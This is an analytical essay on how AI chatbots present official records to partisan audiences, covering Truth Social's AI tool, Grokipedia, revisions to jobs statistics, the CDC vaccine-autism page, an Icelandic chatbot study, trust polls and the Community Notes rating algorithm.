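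The Bulwark, a news site founded by conservative critics of Trump, tested the tool again in November 2025 with five questions. Asked first whether Trump's tariffs cost Americans money, the tool said yes, according to The Independent's *Trump’s own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims*. It also rejected his claims about the 2020 election, January 6, grocery prices and the wars he says he has ended. Its answer about January 6 cited "official and contemporaneous records" that blamed a crowd mobilised by his false claims of election fraud, according to Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs, January 6*.

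The five questions depend on different kinds of evidence. Official statistics can show whether grocery prices have risen, and certified results and court rulings are direct evidence about the 2020 election. Determining who pays for tariffs requires economic analysis. Whether Trump has ended a war depends partly on whether a ceasefire counts, so a supporter could object to the tool's answer ("None") without disputing any record.

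Reports of the test give little detail about which sources the tool cited. Particle.news' *Truth Social’s Perplexity-Powered AI Contradicts Trump on Tariffs, 2020 Election* mentions only that the sources differed from those in Perplexity's public product. So a company can change the links without getting the answers its owner would like. This may be because conservative outlets also report court rulings and price figures, or because the model had learned the facts in training and the links had little influence on what it wrote. The second explanation would be worse for anchoring, because readers who opened a link might not find support for the answer.

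Five questions from a hostile news site aren't a representative sample, and the tests didn't measure whether Truth Social's users believed the answers. In theory, users should find these answers unusually persuasive because they embarrass the platform's owner, but users might instead decide that Perplexity is biased.

### Same records or different ones?

Rand sums up the findings from X as "different political tribes, different AI referees". That could mean that Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots but get the same facts, or that they also get different facts. The first would be a much smaller problem, and could even help if people accept unwelcome figures more readily from a chatbot they like.

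Most of the evidence so far is closer to the first. Grok and Perplexity often differ on particular posts, but both rate Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, and Truth Social's tool contradicted Trump even with a conservative set of links. The bots that He and colleagues restricted to left- or right-leaning outlets also judged most headlines correctly, although both could consult fact-checkers. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI. Grok still sided with fact-checkers* reports a similar conclusion from Dan Williams, who argues that Grok has converged with its competitors on information that reflects expert opinion, despite Musk's efforts to change it.

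Shared training data may be one reason. The Decoder suggests this explanation for Grok 4.3, which gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Washington Post's test but still leaned left more often than right. But that test was about policy, and chatbots can agree on facts while differing in their opinions, or the reverse.

The strongest evidence of divergence comes from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

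The researchers trace this difference to the politicians' ideology. On both sites, a biography's author seems more conservative when the politician has a more conservative voting record, but the relationship is about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Its biographies may therefore be closer to how each politician's own side would describe them, rather than uniformly right-wing. Grokipedia gave no extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money.

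A biography can sound conservative and still report every vote correctly, so this is better evidence of different framing than of different records. But other AI systems also consult reference works written by AI, so a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia instead of the congressional voting record could repeat Grokipedia's framing to people who never chose Grok.

The similarity between chatbots also depends on their owners' decisions. Rand thinks it would be trivial for someone like Sam Altman to shift a chatbot's answers on an issue he chose. Companies have a commercial reason not to, since Republicans said they were modestly more interested in using models instructed to be neutral. But when He and colleagues let people choose between openly partisan lists of sources, most liberals and conservatives chose their own side's list, so there may be a market for slanted chatbots too.

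Rival chatbots would probably disagree least about certified vote counts and headline statistics, because a false figure is easy to expose. They would be more likely to differ in which figures they choose. If asked whether crime is getting worse, one chatbot could report a fall since last year and another a rise over ten years, both with links to the FBI.

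## What happens when the official record is revised, disputed or missing?

A chatbot can quote an official source accurately and still mislead people, because the agency may have since revised the figure or dropped a conclusion that the evidence still supports. Sometimes nobody collected the data. A good answer gives the date of any figure that may change, separates an agency's position from the evidence when experts dispute that position, and states when there is no record.

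### One month, three numbers

In early July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that American employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It cut the estimate to 14,000 on 1 August (*The Employment Situation*, 2025), then to a loss of 13,000 on 5 September (*Current Employment Statistics Highlights*, 2025). All three numbers were official, and each was correct to quote until the Bureau revised it.

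The early figures change mainly because many employers answer late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), the Bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th of the month. It has 10 to 16 days to collect answers before the first estimate. In 2024 about 60% of participating employers replied in time for that estimate, 89% for the second and 91% for the third. The Bureau also recalculates its seasonal adjustment with each new estimate, to allow for regular patterns such as ski resorts hiring in winter. Once a year it checks the survey against state unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers must file.

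Between 2003 and mid-2025, the first and third estimates of monthly job growth differed by an average of 51,000 jobs. The June 2025 revision was about three times as large. Nearly half of that summer's revisions came from government employers, especially in state and local education, who often report late. Upward and downward revisions almost cancel out over the years, averaging +9,000 jobs, so the first estimates have not consistently overstated job growth for whoever was president. Decker (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, finds that revisions tend to be small but have grown in recent years.

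A monthly change has to reach about 136,000 jobs to be statistically significant, so the second and third estimates for June 2025 both mean that employment barely changed, even though news reports would describe one as a gain and the other as a loss.

The Bureau first estimated that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026. It raised the estimate to 60,000 in its *Employment Situation Summary* (2026) of 6 November, then cut it to 3,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2026) of 4 December. A chatbot that searches the web today could find any of the three figures on a government site. It should give the latest figure with its date, and add that the earlier estimates were higher and that 3,000 is too small to distinguish from zero. Otherwise, someone who remembers 60,000 may conclude that the chatbot or the Bureau is lying.

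The same warning would be wrong for the unemployment rate, which comes from a separate survey of households. The Bureau normally revises that rate only once a year, when it updates the seasonal adjustment. If a chatbot attached "subject to revision" to every statistic, people would learn to ignore the phrase.

### The dismissal of the commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau lowered its job estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his posts, in which he alleged that she "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad. He pointed to two occasions in 2024 when the Bureau had overstated job growth, by about 818,000 and by 112,000.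 But the Bureau had announced both corrections itself before election day, which counts against his claim that it was trying to help Harris.

Bloom and colleagues write that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence. One of them, Erica Groshen, used to run the Bureau and may be inclined to defend it, but people Trump chose for the job have also contradicted him. William Beach, whom he appointed commissioner in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless", according to Fortune (2025). Brett Matsumoto, whom he nominated in 2026, told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, the Miami Herald reported. Matsumoto's statement is especially credible because he had a reason not to contradict the president.

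Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto, who had joined the Bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Hours earlier, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer. It has also reported job losses in several months since her dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it now produces whatever figures the president wants.

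The Bureau has become weaker in other ways. It lost many experienced staff in 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. To save money, it cut the sample of prices it uses to calculate inflation and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. If someone asks a chatbot whether the jobs figures are rigged, it should distinguish these problems from Trump's allegation. There is no evidence that anyone faked the numbers, but there are good reasons to worry that some will become less precise.

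Faking Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data would be difficult. Reason's *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now*, an opinion piece, notes that more than 1,000 permanent employees work on the data and could expose any manipulation, and that outside analysts would notice if the many subtotals didn't add up. It argues that a government that wants to hide bad news would probably delay or drop reports instead. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026), also thinks staff would report actual meddling, and that Trump's rhetoric and the lack of money may do more harm in the long run.

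### Putting a price on trust

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy, using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index rose from an average of 251 in the week before the dismissal to 378 in the week that began with it.

Other news broke on the same day, including the jobs revisions and the resignation of Federal Reserve governor Adriana Kugler. The researchers first used past jobs reports to estimate how much the revisions alone would have raised the index, then subtracted that amount, which left a rise of 118 points. They then searched Google News and found that 47 of the week's 253 articles mentioning "uncertainty" also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so they attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

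Earlier research linked a 90-point rise in the monthly index to a 1.1% fall in industrial production. If the whole economy responds in the same proportion, a 22-point rise lasting one week implies a loss of about $19 billion. The Bureau's annual budget is $704 million, so Bloom and colleagues conclude that damaging trust in its figures cost roughly $25 for every $1 the government spends on them.

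This estimate is very rough. Dividing the rise between McEntarfer and Kugler by how many articles mentioned each gives a loss of $73 billion instead. The estimate also relies on the assumption that total output falls by the same percentage as industrial production, which usually swings more than the rest of the economy, and some of the lost activity may only have been delayed. More important here, the index measures newspaper coverage, so an article about the dismissal would raise it even if every reader still believed the jobs figures. The fall in Democrats' trust in federal economic data is more direct evidence that people's opinions changed.

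### An agency changes its conclusion

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page stated that studies show "no link", according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). In the new version, the agency said the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. National Memo, a left-leaning site, reports that the change stunned CDC scientists. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) connects the change to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines.

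The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies rejected the new wording and repeated that decades of research had found no link between vaccines and autism. In March 2026 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reached the same conclusion in *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know*. By August Trump had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them. But Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026).

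The CDC's page is the best source for the agency's position on vaccines and autism, but how well it answers whether vaccines cause autism depends on the research behind it. If a parent asks a chatbot that question, the reply "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link" would accurately report the agency's position but mislead the parent, because it suggests that scientists have found something new.

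Requiring studies to rule out any link between vaccines and autism sets an impossible standard, because no study can rule out every conceivable effect of anything. By that standard, the CDC couldn't even state that bread doesn't cause autism. Large studies can show that if vaccines had a sizeable effect on autism, researchers would very probably have seen it by now.

The likelihood ratio helps show how much weight the new page deserves. Suppose a reader thinks an agency under Kennedy would have published this text with probability 0.95 if vaccines caused autism and 0.90 if they didn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so if the reader first gave the claim a 1% chance of being true, they should now give it about 1.05%. A large new study that found a link would deserve far more weight, whoever published it.

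A chatbot could therefore treat every agency reversal the same way, by checking whether the evidence changed or only the officials did. In this case, it might tell the parent that large studies have found no link, that the CDC has stated since November 2025 that a link hasn't been ruled out, and that medical bodies disagree with the CDC. The parent would learn about the dispute without concluding that the research is evenly divided.

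Some conservatives will see this as the chatbot siding with the medical establishment against an elected government. The complaint would be fair if the chatbot had treated the CDC as the final authority under Biden and started checking the evidence behind its conclusions only under Trump. The studies were the reason to believe the old page, too, and a chatbot that had cited them all along would now have less to explain.

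Anchoring can make this problem worse. A model trained mostly on older text has probably learned that there is no link. If its maker tells it to search the web and prefer government sites, it will find the new page, so it could give a better answer with web search turned off.

### When there is no record

The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. A 43-day government shutdown stopped the Bureau from surveying households that month, for the first time in the survey's history, and its charts now show a gap. A chatbot asked for the October rate should explain that nobody collected the data, and offer the September and November rates. It could easily mislead people by averaging those two rates and presenting the result as official.

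More often the record exists but the chatbot can't reach it. The Icelandic study of Evrópuvefur gives the most detailed picture of what happens then. It compared answers from the service's own archive with answers from the open web. Einarsson and colleagues ran the study before the service reopened, so they had no questions from the public. They had a model write questions from material on a site that was fact-checking the referendum debate. Five student reviewers produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as accuracy and relevance, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

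A warning that the model lacked enough information appeared in 70% of the answers based on the outdated archive, but in only about 1% of the web answers. Reviewers saw both versions for 179 of the questions. Only the web version answered the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive version did in eight.

Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive fit to publish after minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. This comparison is only suggestive, because the archive may have covered the easier questions. Still, a public service should admit that material is missing rather than guess confidently.

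The reviewers flagged a source in 35% of the web answers but only about one citation in ten, because each answer cited almost six sources on average. They called the source untrustworthy in 87 of their 110 objections and irrelevant in the other 23. They flagged more than a quarter of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU.

The web answers also left out good sources. None of the 287 answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. A reader who opened every link could notice a partisan website but could not notice that RÚV was missing.

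The researchers had told the model to avoid blogs and partisan sites, and their list of trusted domains raised the listed sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. (A site that isn't on the list may still be perfectly good.)

In the separate test of the list's effect, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, and the news outlets it cited had politically balanced audiences. In the service's own answers, the cited outlets' audiences had leaned to the right. Both used the same model and questions, and nearly the same instructions. The main differences were the format in which the researchers collected the citations and a gap of a few days. So a company that checks its chatbot's sources once, in a test version, can't assume that the public version will cite the same ones.

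The 35% figure depends heavily on individual judgement. Usually only one reviewer saw each answer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six answers. The reviewers also knew which answers came from the web, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people who study European affairs may favour the EU, which could make them harsher on its opponents. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, so trustworthy pages are scarcer than for an American asking about unemployment.

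Propagandists can exploit gaps in the official record. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the responses tested. Later research attributed such citations mainly to niche questions with little authoritative material available. When a chatbot lacks an official record, it would do better to say so first and then label whatever else it has found, rather than silently fill the gap.

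Einarsson and colleagues also suggest letting the web version search the service's own archive. This would take few resources, and reviewers had noticed several answers that cited weaker pages when the archive had a better one.

### Who controls the record?

A public service could avoid weak sources by restricting its chatbot to an approved list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this because it concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list. If the list consists of government records, much of that power goes to the government.

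Rewriting the CDC's page used to affect mainly the people who visited it and those who heard about it in the news. If chatbots rely on the page, one edit can change the answers that millions of people get without opening it, and an administration that knows this has more reason to make the edit. An administration can also replace the officials who produce a figure, or stop collecting the data. Someone who distrusts the government therefore has a sensible reason to distrust an AI that depends on its records, even if the AI quotes them all faithfully.

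The best reply to suspicions of tampering is that many records exist in more than one place. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its revisions to total employment back to 1979, along with files of earlier versions of the jobs figures. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis also archive each release, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*. If an official quietly changed an old number, the original would remain in archives that the Labor Department doesn't run.

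State data offer another check because employers file their unemployment insurance records with state agencies, some run by Republicans and others by Democrats. Baker (2026) reports in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that comparison with these records lowered the estimate of job growth by 598,000 for the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 for the following year. The preliminary correction for the year to March 2026 was only 79,000. The Bureau compiles the state records itself, and they arrive months late, so a false monthly figure might go undetected for a while, but it would be hard to sustain for years without the states noticing.

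Revelio Labs, a private workforce data firm, estimated that employment rose by 37,600 jobs in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate was a loss of 6,000. Although one estimate shows a gain and the other a loss, they differ by less than the average revision to the Bureau's own first estimate. A chatbot should report that both found little change, because presenting them as a contradiction would suggest that somebody is lying.

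These checks work unusually well for jobs figures, but no archive can supply October 2025 results for a survey that nobody carried out that month. A vaccine recommendation is a judgement, so nobody can check it by recounting, but people can compare it with the published studies and with the advice of medical bodies and other countries' health agencies. The objection is therefore strongest for institutional judgements and for data that a government stops collecting, and weakest for statistics that states and companies can check.

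Older versions and independent figures also help little if nobody looks at them. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations in only about one answer in ten, so few people are likely to compare a Bureau release with an archived copy and a private estimate. The chatbot would have to do it for them. That would give the AI company more influence, because it would decide which discrepancies are large enough to report to users.

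A company could limit its discretion by publishing its rules in advance. For example, it could promise to save a dated copy of every official page its chatbot cites, to mention any change in an agency's conclusion during the past year, and to show an independent figure beside the official one where a good one exists. Outsiders could then test whether the company applies those rules equally strictly to records that suit Democrats and records that suit Republicans.

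## Which ways of presenting a record appeal to both parties?

Americans say they find data more convincing than any institution's approval, and most want to know how the information was gathered. Chatbot experiments also support explaining the evidence. Four other designs look promising: adding independent data, quoting people who speak against their own side's interest, separating facts from interpretation, and requiring approval from people who usually disagree. But most of the evidence for them comes from surveys, politicians' statements and social media posts, and researchers have hardly tested these designs in chatbots.

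### What people say makes information factual

AP-NORC has asked Americans several times how likely they are to consider information factual if it has certain features. The table shows the share who said "extremely" or "very" likely.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in data | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Verified by scientists | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Verified by an academic institution | 43% | 41% | 39% |
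| From a non-partisan source | 40% | 39% | 39% |
| Verified by federal agencies | 26% | 29% | 19% |
| Verified by the media | 18% | 15% | 17% |
| Verified by a business | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| From someone you agree with politically | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Verified by an AI | not asked | not asked | 9% |

Federal approval lost about a third of its appeal in two years, while data lost almost none. But much of the data Americans see about their country comes from federal agencies. A chatbot could say that an unemployment rate comes from interviews with tens of thousands of households, or that the government has confirmed it, and the poll suggests people would respond better to the first description. However, someone who thinks the Bureau of Labor Statistics invents its numbers may not count them as data.

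In the same poll, 71% said it was extremely or very important that factual information come with an explanation of how it was gathered. Giving more than one viewpoint mattered to 63%, and leaving out opinions mattered to 56%.

The published 2026 results don't break these answers down by party, but some 2019 results do. According to AP-NORC's *Americans Struggle with What Information to Trust* (2019), at least six in ten people in each party said facts must be based in data, and at least eight in ten said they must be accurate, complete and transparent. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the input of scientists (72% to 40%) and academics (57% to 30%). A company that responded to distrust of federal agencies by citing universities instead might therefore widen the gap in trust between the parties.

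These responses describe how people think they judge facts. Only 21% said it was important for information to include things they agree with. But in the small experiment with partisan ChatGPT answers, readers rated the answers that suited their politics as more competent and more moral.

USAFacts, which paid for the poll, is acting on the results. It announced in *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) that it would launch tools this autumn to supply government data inside AI platforms. The USAFacts name may reassure people who distrust government agencies, but the data still comes from those agencies.

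### Explaining the evidence

In an experiment, Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted written notes explaining an error more than warning flags that gave no explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.63 for a note from ordinary users, 0.59 for a flag from experts and 0.57 for a flag from ordinary users. Since people trusted the users' flag slightly less than the experts', the note's advantage must have come from its explanation and not from who wrote it.

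Replacing an expert flag with an explanatory note raised trust among supporters of both parties, but more among Biden supporters (4.5 to 7.4 points out of 100, depending on the post's politics) than among Trump supporters (2.3 to 4.2 points). The increase was smallest when the misleading post suited Trump supporters. Average trust in the notes was 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters. Explaining a correction can therefore make it more acceptable to both groups while widening the gap between them.

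In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the instructions they gave a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. The chatbot still persuaded people under most instructions, but its effect disappeared when they told it not to use factual evidence.

Factual claims can also persuade when they are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Official records are useful here mainly as a check on the chatbot, which can't persuade people with made-up figures if every figure has to match a record.

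Explaining a method usually means admitting some uncertainty, which a company might fear would put people off. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with figures such as unemployment and migration, mostly in Britain. Adding a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. So a chatbot that reports a jobs figure can probably include the margin of error without losing much trust, as long as it states the margin as a number.

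However, what the explanation covers matters. Li and Aral found that telling people how AI search works did not increase their trust in its answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it explains how an agency produced a statistic. That kind of explanation is closer to what the 71% in the AP-NORC poll asked for.

### Adding data from somewhere else

For a reader who distrusts an agency, a matching figure from an independent source should count for more than any number of links to the agency itself. Of the five designs, this one follows most clearly from probability theory but has the least experimental support. No experiment in this literature gave people an official figure with and without independent confirmation and compared what Republicans and Democrats then believed.

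Naming the source may not help much. Verification by a business impresses even fewer people than verification by a federal agency, so "a private payroll firm agrees" is unlikely to work as an appeal to authority. The chatbot would have to explain why the agreement matters, for example that the firm counts jobs from the payrolls it processes and not from the government's survey. Adding links would not replace that explanation, because Ding and colleagues found that five citations did not earn significantly more trust than one.

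Independent figures also don't always agree with the official number. A chatbot that includes them only when they do is cherry-picking, and a reader who discovers this will have a new reason to distrust it.

### Quoting people who speak against their side's interest

People are more likely to believe a claim when the speaker would have preferred it to be false, so a government's bad economic news is more convincing than its good news. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), using the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide whether sick and elderly people received care. Participants read either no correction or one from a Republican politician, a Democratic politician or a non-partisan medical group. The Republican's correction worked best, and it worked on people of both parties.

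Berinsky also found that merely repeating a rumour can strengthen belief in it, so a chatbot should probably begin with what is true and mention the rumour only briefly.

Two later experiments had similar results. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested corrections of climate misinformation and found that Republicans speaking against their party's interest were the most persuasive, especially to Republican readers. Clayton and Willer (2023) found that statements affirming the legitimacy of the 2020 election raised Republican voters' faith in elections more when they came from Republican politicians than from Democratic ones. In all three studies, Republicans corrected claims that suited their own party, so the studies offer little evidence of how Democrats would respond to a Democrat who contradicted their side.

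Only 12% of respondents in an AP-NORC poll admitted that they would be very likely to consider something factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically.

Some official records are backed by an official whose own party would have preferred a different result. Brad Raffensperger, the Georgia secretary of state who certified Joe Biden's victory in 2020, is a Republican who had supported Donald Trump. A chatbot that gives the certified count could mention his party and his support for Trump in one sentence. But voters may stop seeing a politician who breaks with their party as a member of it, and many of Trump's supporters came to see Raffensperger as an opponent.

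A chatbot can also cherry-pick, because if it searches hard enough it can find a dissenter in either party on almost any question. Raffensperger is worth quoting because he was in charge of the count. Quoting a Republican senator from another state who accepted the result would add much less.

Researchers haven't tested this design directly in a chatbot. The closest result is from He and colleagues, whose participants accepted a true headline that suited their own side even when a bot from the other side confirmed it.

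### Keeping the fact apart from the interpretation

Bisgaard found that people can accept that the economy has grown and still disagree about who deserves the credit, so a chatbot should present economic facts separately from claims about their causes. It could report that unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.4% and then, in a separate paragraph, set out what economists think about the causes.

This also helps reconcile two things people told AP-NORC they want: facts without opinions, and more than one viewpoint. An answer usually needs a second viewpoint when it explains why a candidate lost, but not when it reports the certified vote total.

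In a 2018 Pew Research Center quiz, only 26% of adults correctly classified all five factual statements, although 62% of people say it is easy to distinguish fact from opinion. Members of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual when it suited their side. A chatbot may therefore need to label which of its statements are fact and which are opinion, since readers will otherwise classify them differently.

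Readers give higher ratings to chatbots that are instructed to be neutral, but this finding is about questions of values, where there is often no record to separate from opinion. The evidence on factual claims comes from X, where people who rate users' notes penalise those that contain opinion or speculation. X also gives AI note writers a tool that predicts whether a note will seem helpful, partly by checking whether it addresses the claim without adding an opinion.

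Separating fact from interpretation still leaves the chatbot to select which fact to report. A person who asks why prices rose wants an interpretation, so a chatbot that gave only the inflation rate would not answer the question.

### Requiring approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X are short explanations that users write for posts they consider misleading. X displays a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* has a similar requirement. The X team set out the original method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the system, and the online essay *Community Notes by X* explains the mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

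1. Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. The software looks for patterns in who likes which notes, and uses them to place every rater and every note on a scale. Nobody tells it anyone's politics, but the raters' positions closely match left and right.
3. It predicts each rating as the sum of four terms: *overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)*.
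4. It picks the values that best fit all the ratings, while pulling scores towards zero. A note with few ratings can't overcome this pull, and in practice it needs about ten.
5. X displays the note if its score passes a threshold, which is 0.40 in the basic version of the published algorithm.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, all at −1 on the scale, and 20 right-leaning raters, all at +1, judge two notes. The overall average rating is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. One note exposes a faked photograph of a shark, and both groups give it an average of 0.8. The other criticises a Republican senator. Every left-leaning rater gives it 1 and every right-leaning rater gives it 0, so its average is also 0.8.

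Ignoring the pull towards zero, the shark note scores 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.6 equals the 0.8 that both sides gave it. The senator note scores only 0.3. Its position of −0.5 accounts for the rest, adding half a point for raters on the left (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1) and subtracting half a point for those on the right (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). X would show the shark note and hide the senator note, even though the two would have tied in an ordinary vote.

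Under this method, notes that cite trustworthy or unbiased sources tend to receive better ratings, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). But raters rarely reach a consensus on notes about contentious political issues, so the system can suppress a correction even when the evidence is indisputable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict. Of these, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, while the other four-fifths were left undecided.

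Certified election results would be a hard case for Community Notes. If enough right-leaning raters rejected a note that gave the Georgia count, X would not display it, however accurate the count was. Community Notes also can't confirm a true post, so it won't help someone who doubts a correct unemployment figure. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post people asked it about, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Contributors had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts that people had questioned, but X's rules don't allow it to display such notes.

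### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors still rate. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose 86% in about a year.

Part of this success comes from choosing easy cases. The AI writer uses one model to skip posts that are unlikely to end up with a helpful note and another to delete its notes when early ratings look bad. That saves volunteers' time, but such a system will tend to avoid subjects on which the parties can't agree. Outsiders can also run AI writers, but X itself runs the six that dominate, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) by the researcher Renée DiResta.

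*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, each labeled as AI-written. The study used more than 108,000 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

Raters preferred the AI's notes overall, and Li and Bakker conclude that this was true across the political spectrum. But their results imply that the preference was much weaker on the right. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

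The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, and cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often too. Human writers were far more likely to link to other posts on X. Raters as a whole were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources (58% to 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% to 22%). They were also more likely to say the AI's notes weren't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

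A chatbot can't easily copy this system, because it writes a new answer for every user and can't wait for ten people to rate each one. A company could ask a politically mixed panel to approve standard explanations of common topics, such as how states certify votes. Or it could train a model to predict what such a panel would accept, as X does. Either way, it would need an exception for well-documented facts, or one party could veto them. Nobody appears to have tested whether people trust a chatbot's answer more when they learn both sides approved it.

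### "Is violent crime rising?"

Three answers to the same question show what these designs can do together. They use the figures available in February 2026, so a chatbot answering today should look for newer ones. The simplest answer relies on the FBI's authority:

> No. According to the FBI, violent crime fell by 4.5% in 2024.

With a link, this shows that the chatbot didn't invent the figure. It offers nothing to a reader who distrusts the FBI.

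A longer answer explains where the figure comes from and adds other data:

> Probably not. Police recorded 4.5% fewer violent crimes and 15% fewer murders in 2024 than in 2023, according to totals they send to the FBI. These totals leave out unreported crimes. A separate government survey, which asks people whether they have been victims, found no clear change, with 22.5 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2023 and 23.3 in 2024. In 35 cities tracked by the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, homicides fell by another 21% in 2025.

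This is more useful to someone who suspects the FBI altered the totals, because the think tank gets its figures from the cities. It also helps someone who thinks victims have stopped calling the police, since the survey doesn't depend on police reports. A reader who believes police departments are downgrading serious assaults can look at murders, which are much harder to hide.

The extra data complicate the answer because the survey doesn't confirm the fall. But the survey is the main evidence on unreported crime, and without it the chatbot would have no good answer to a sceptic who already knew about it. A company that only wanted to persuade people would be tempted to leave it out. The FBI has also revised its figures before, first reporting a fall in violent crime for 2022 and later showing a rise.

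Neither answer deals with politics. A third could keep everything in the second and add:

The FBI published the 2024 figures in August 2025, under President Trump, although they cover President Biden's last full year. The figures don't show why crime fell, and researchers disagree about the causes.

A Republican may suspect that Biden's officials would have invented a fall in crime, but Trump's FBI published this one. A Democrat who distrusts Trump's FBI can see that it had little reason to flatter Biden. The last sentence lets both accept the figure without crediting either president.

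This works only because of the timing. A fall in crime in 2025 is good news for both Trump and the mayors, many of them Democrats, whose police departments supply the numbers, so nobody who reports it is speaking against their own interest. For that year, a chatbot would have to rely more on the survey of victims and on death certificates, which record homicides separately from police data.
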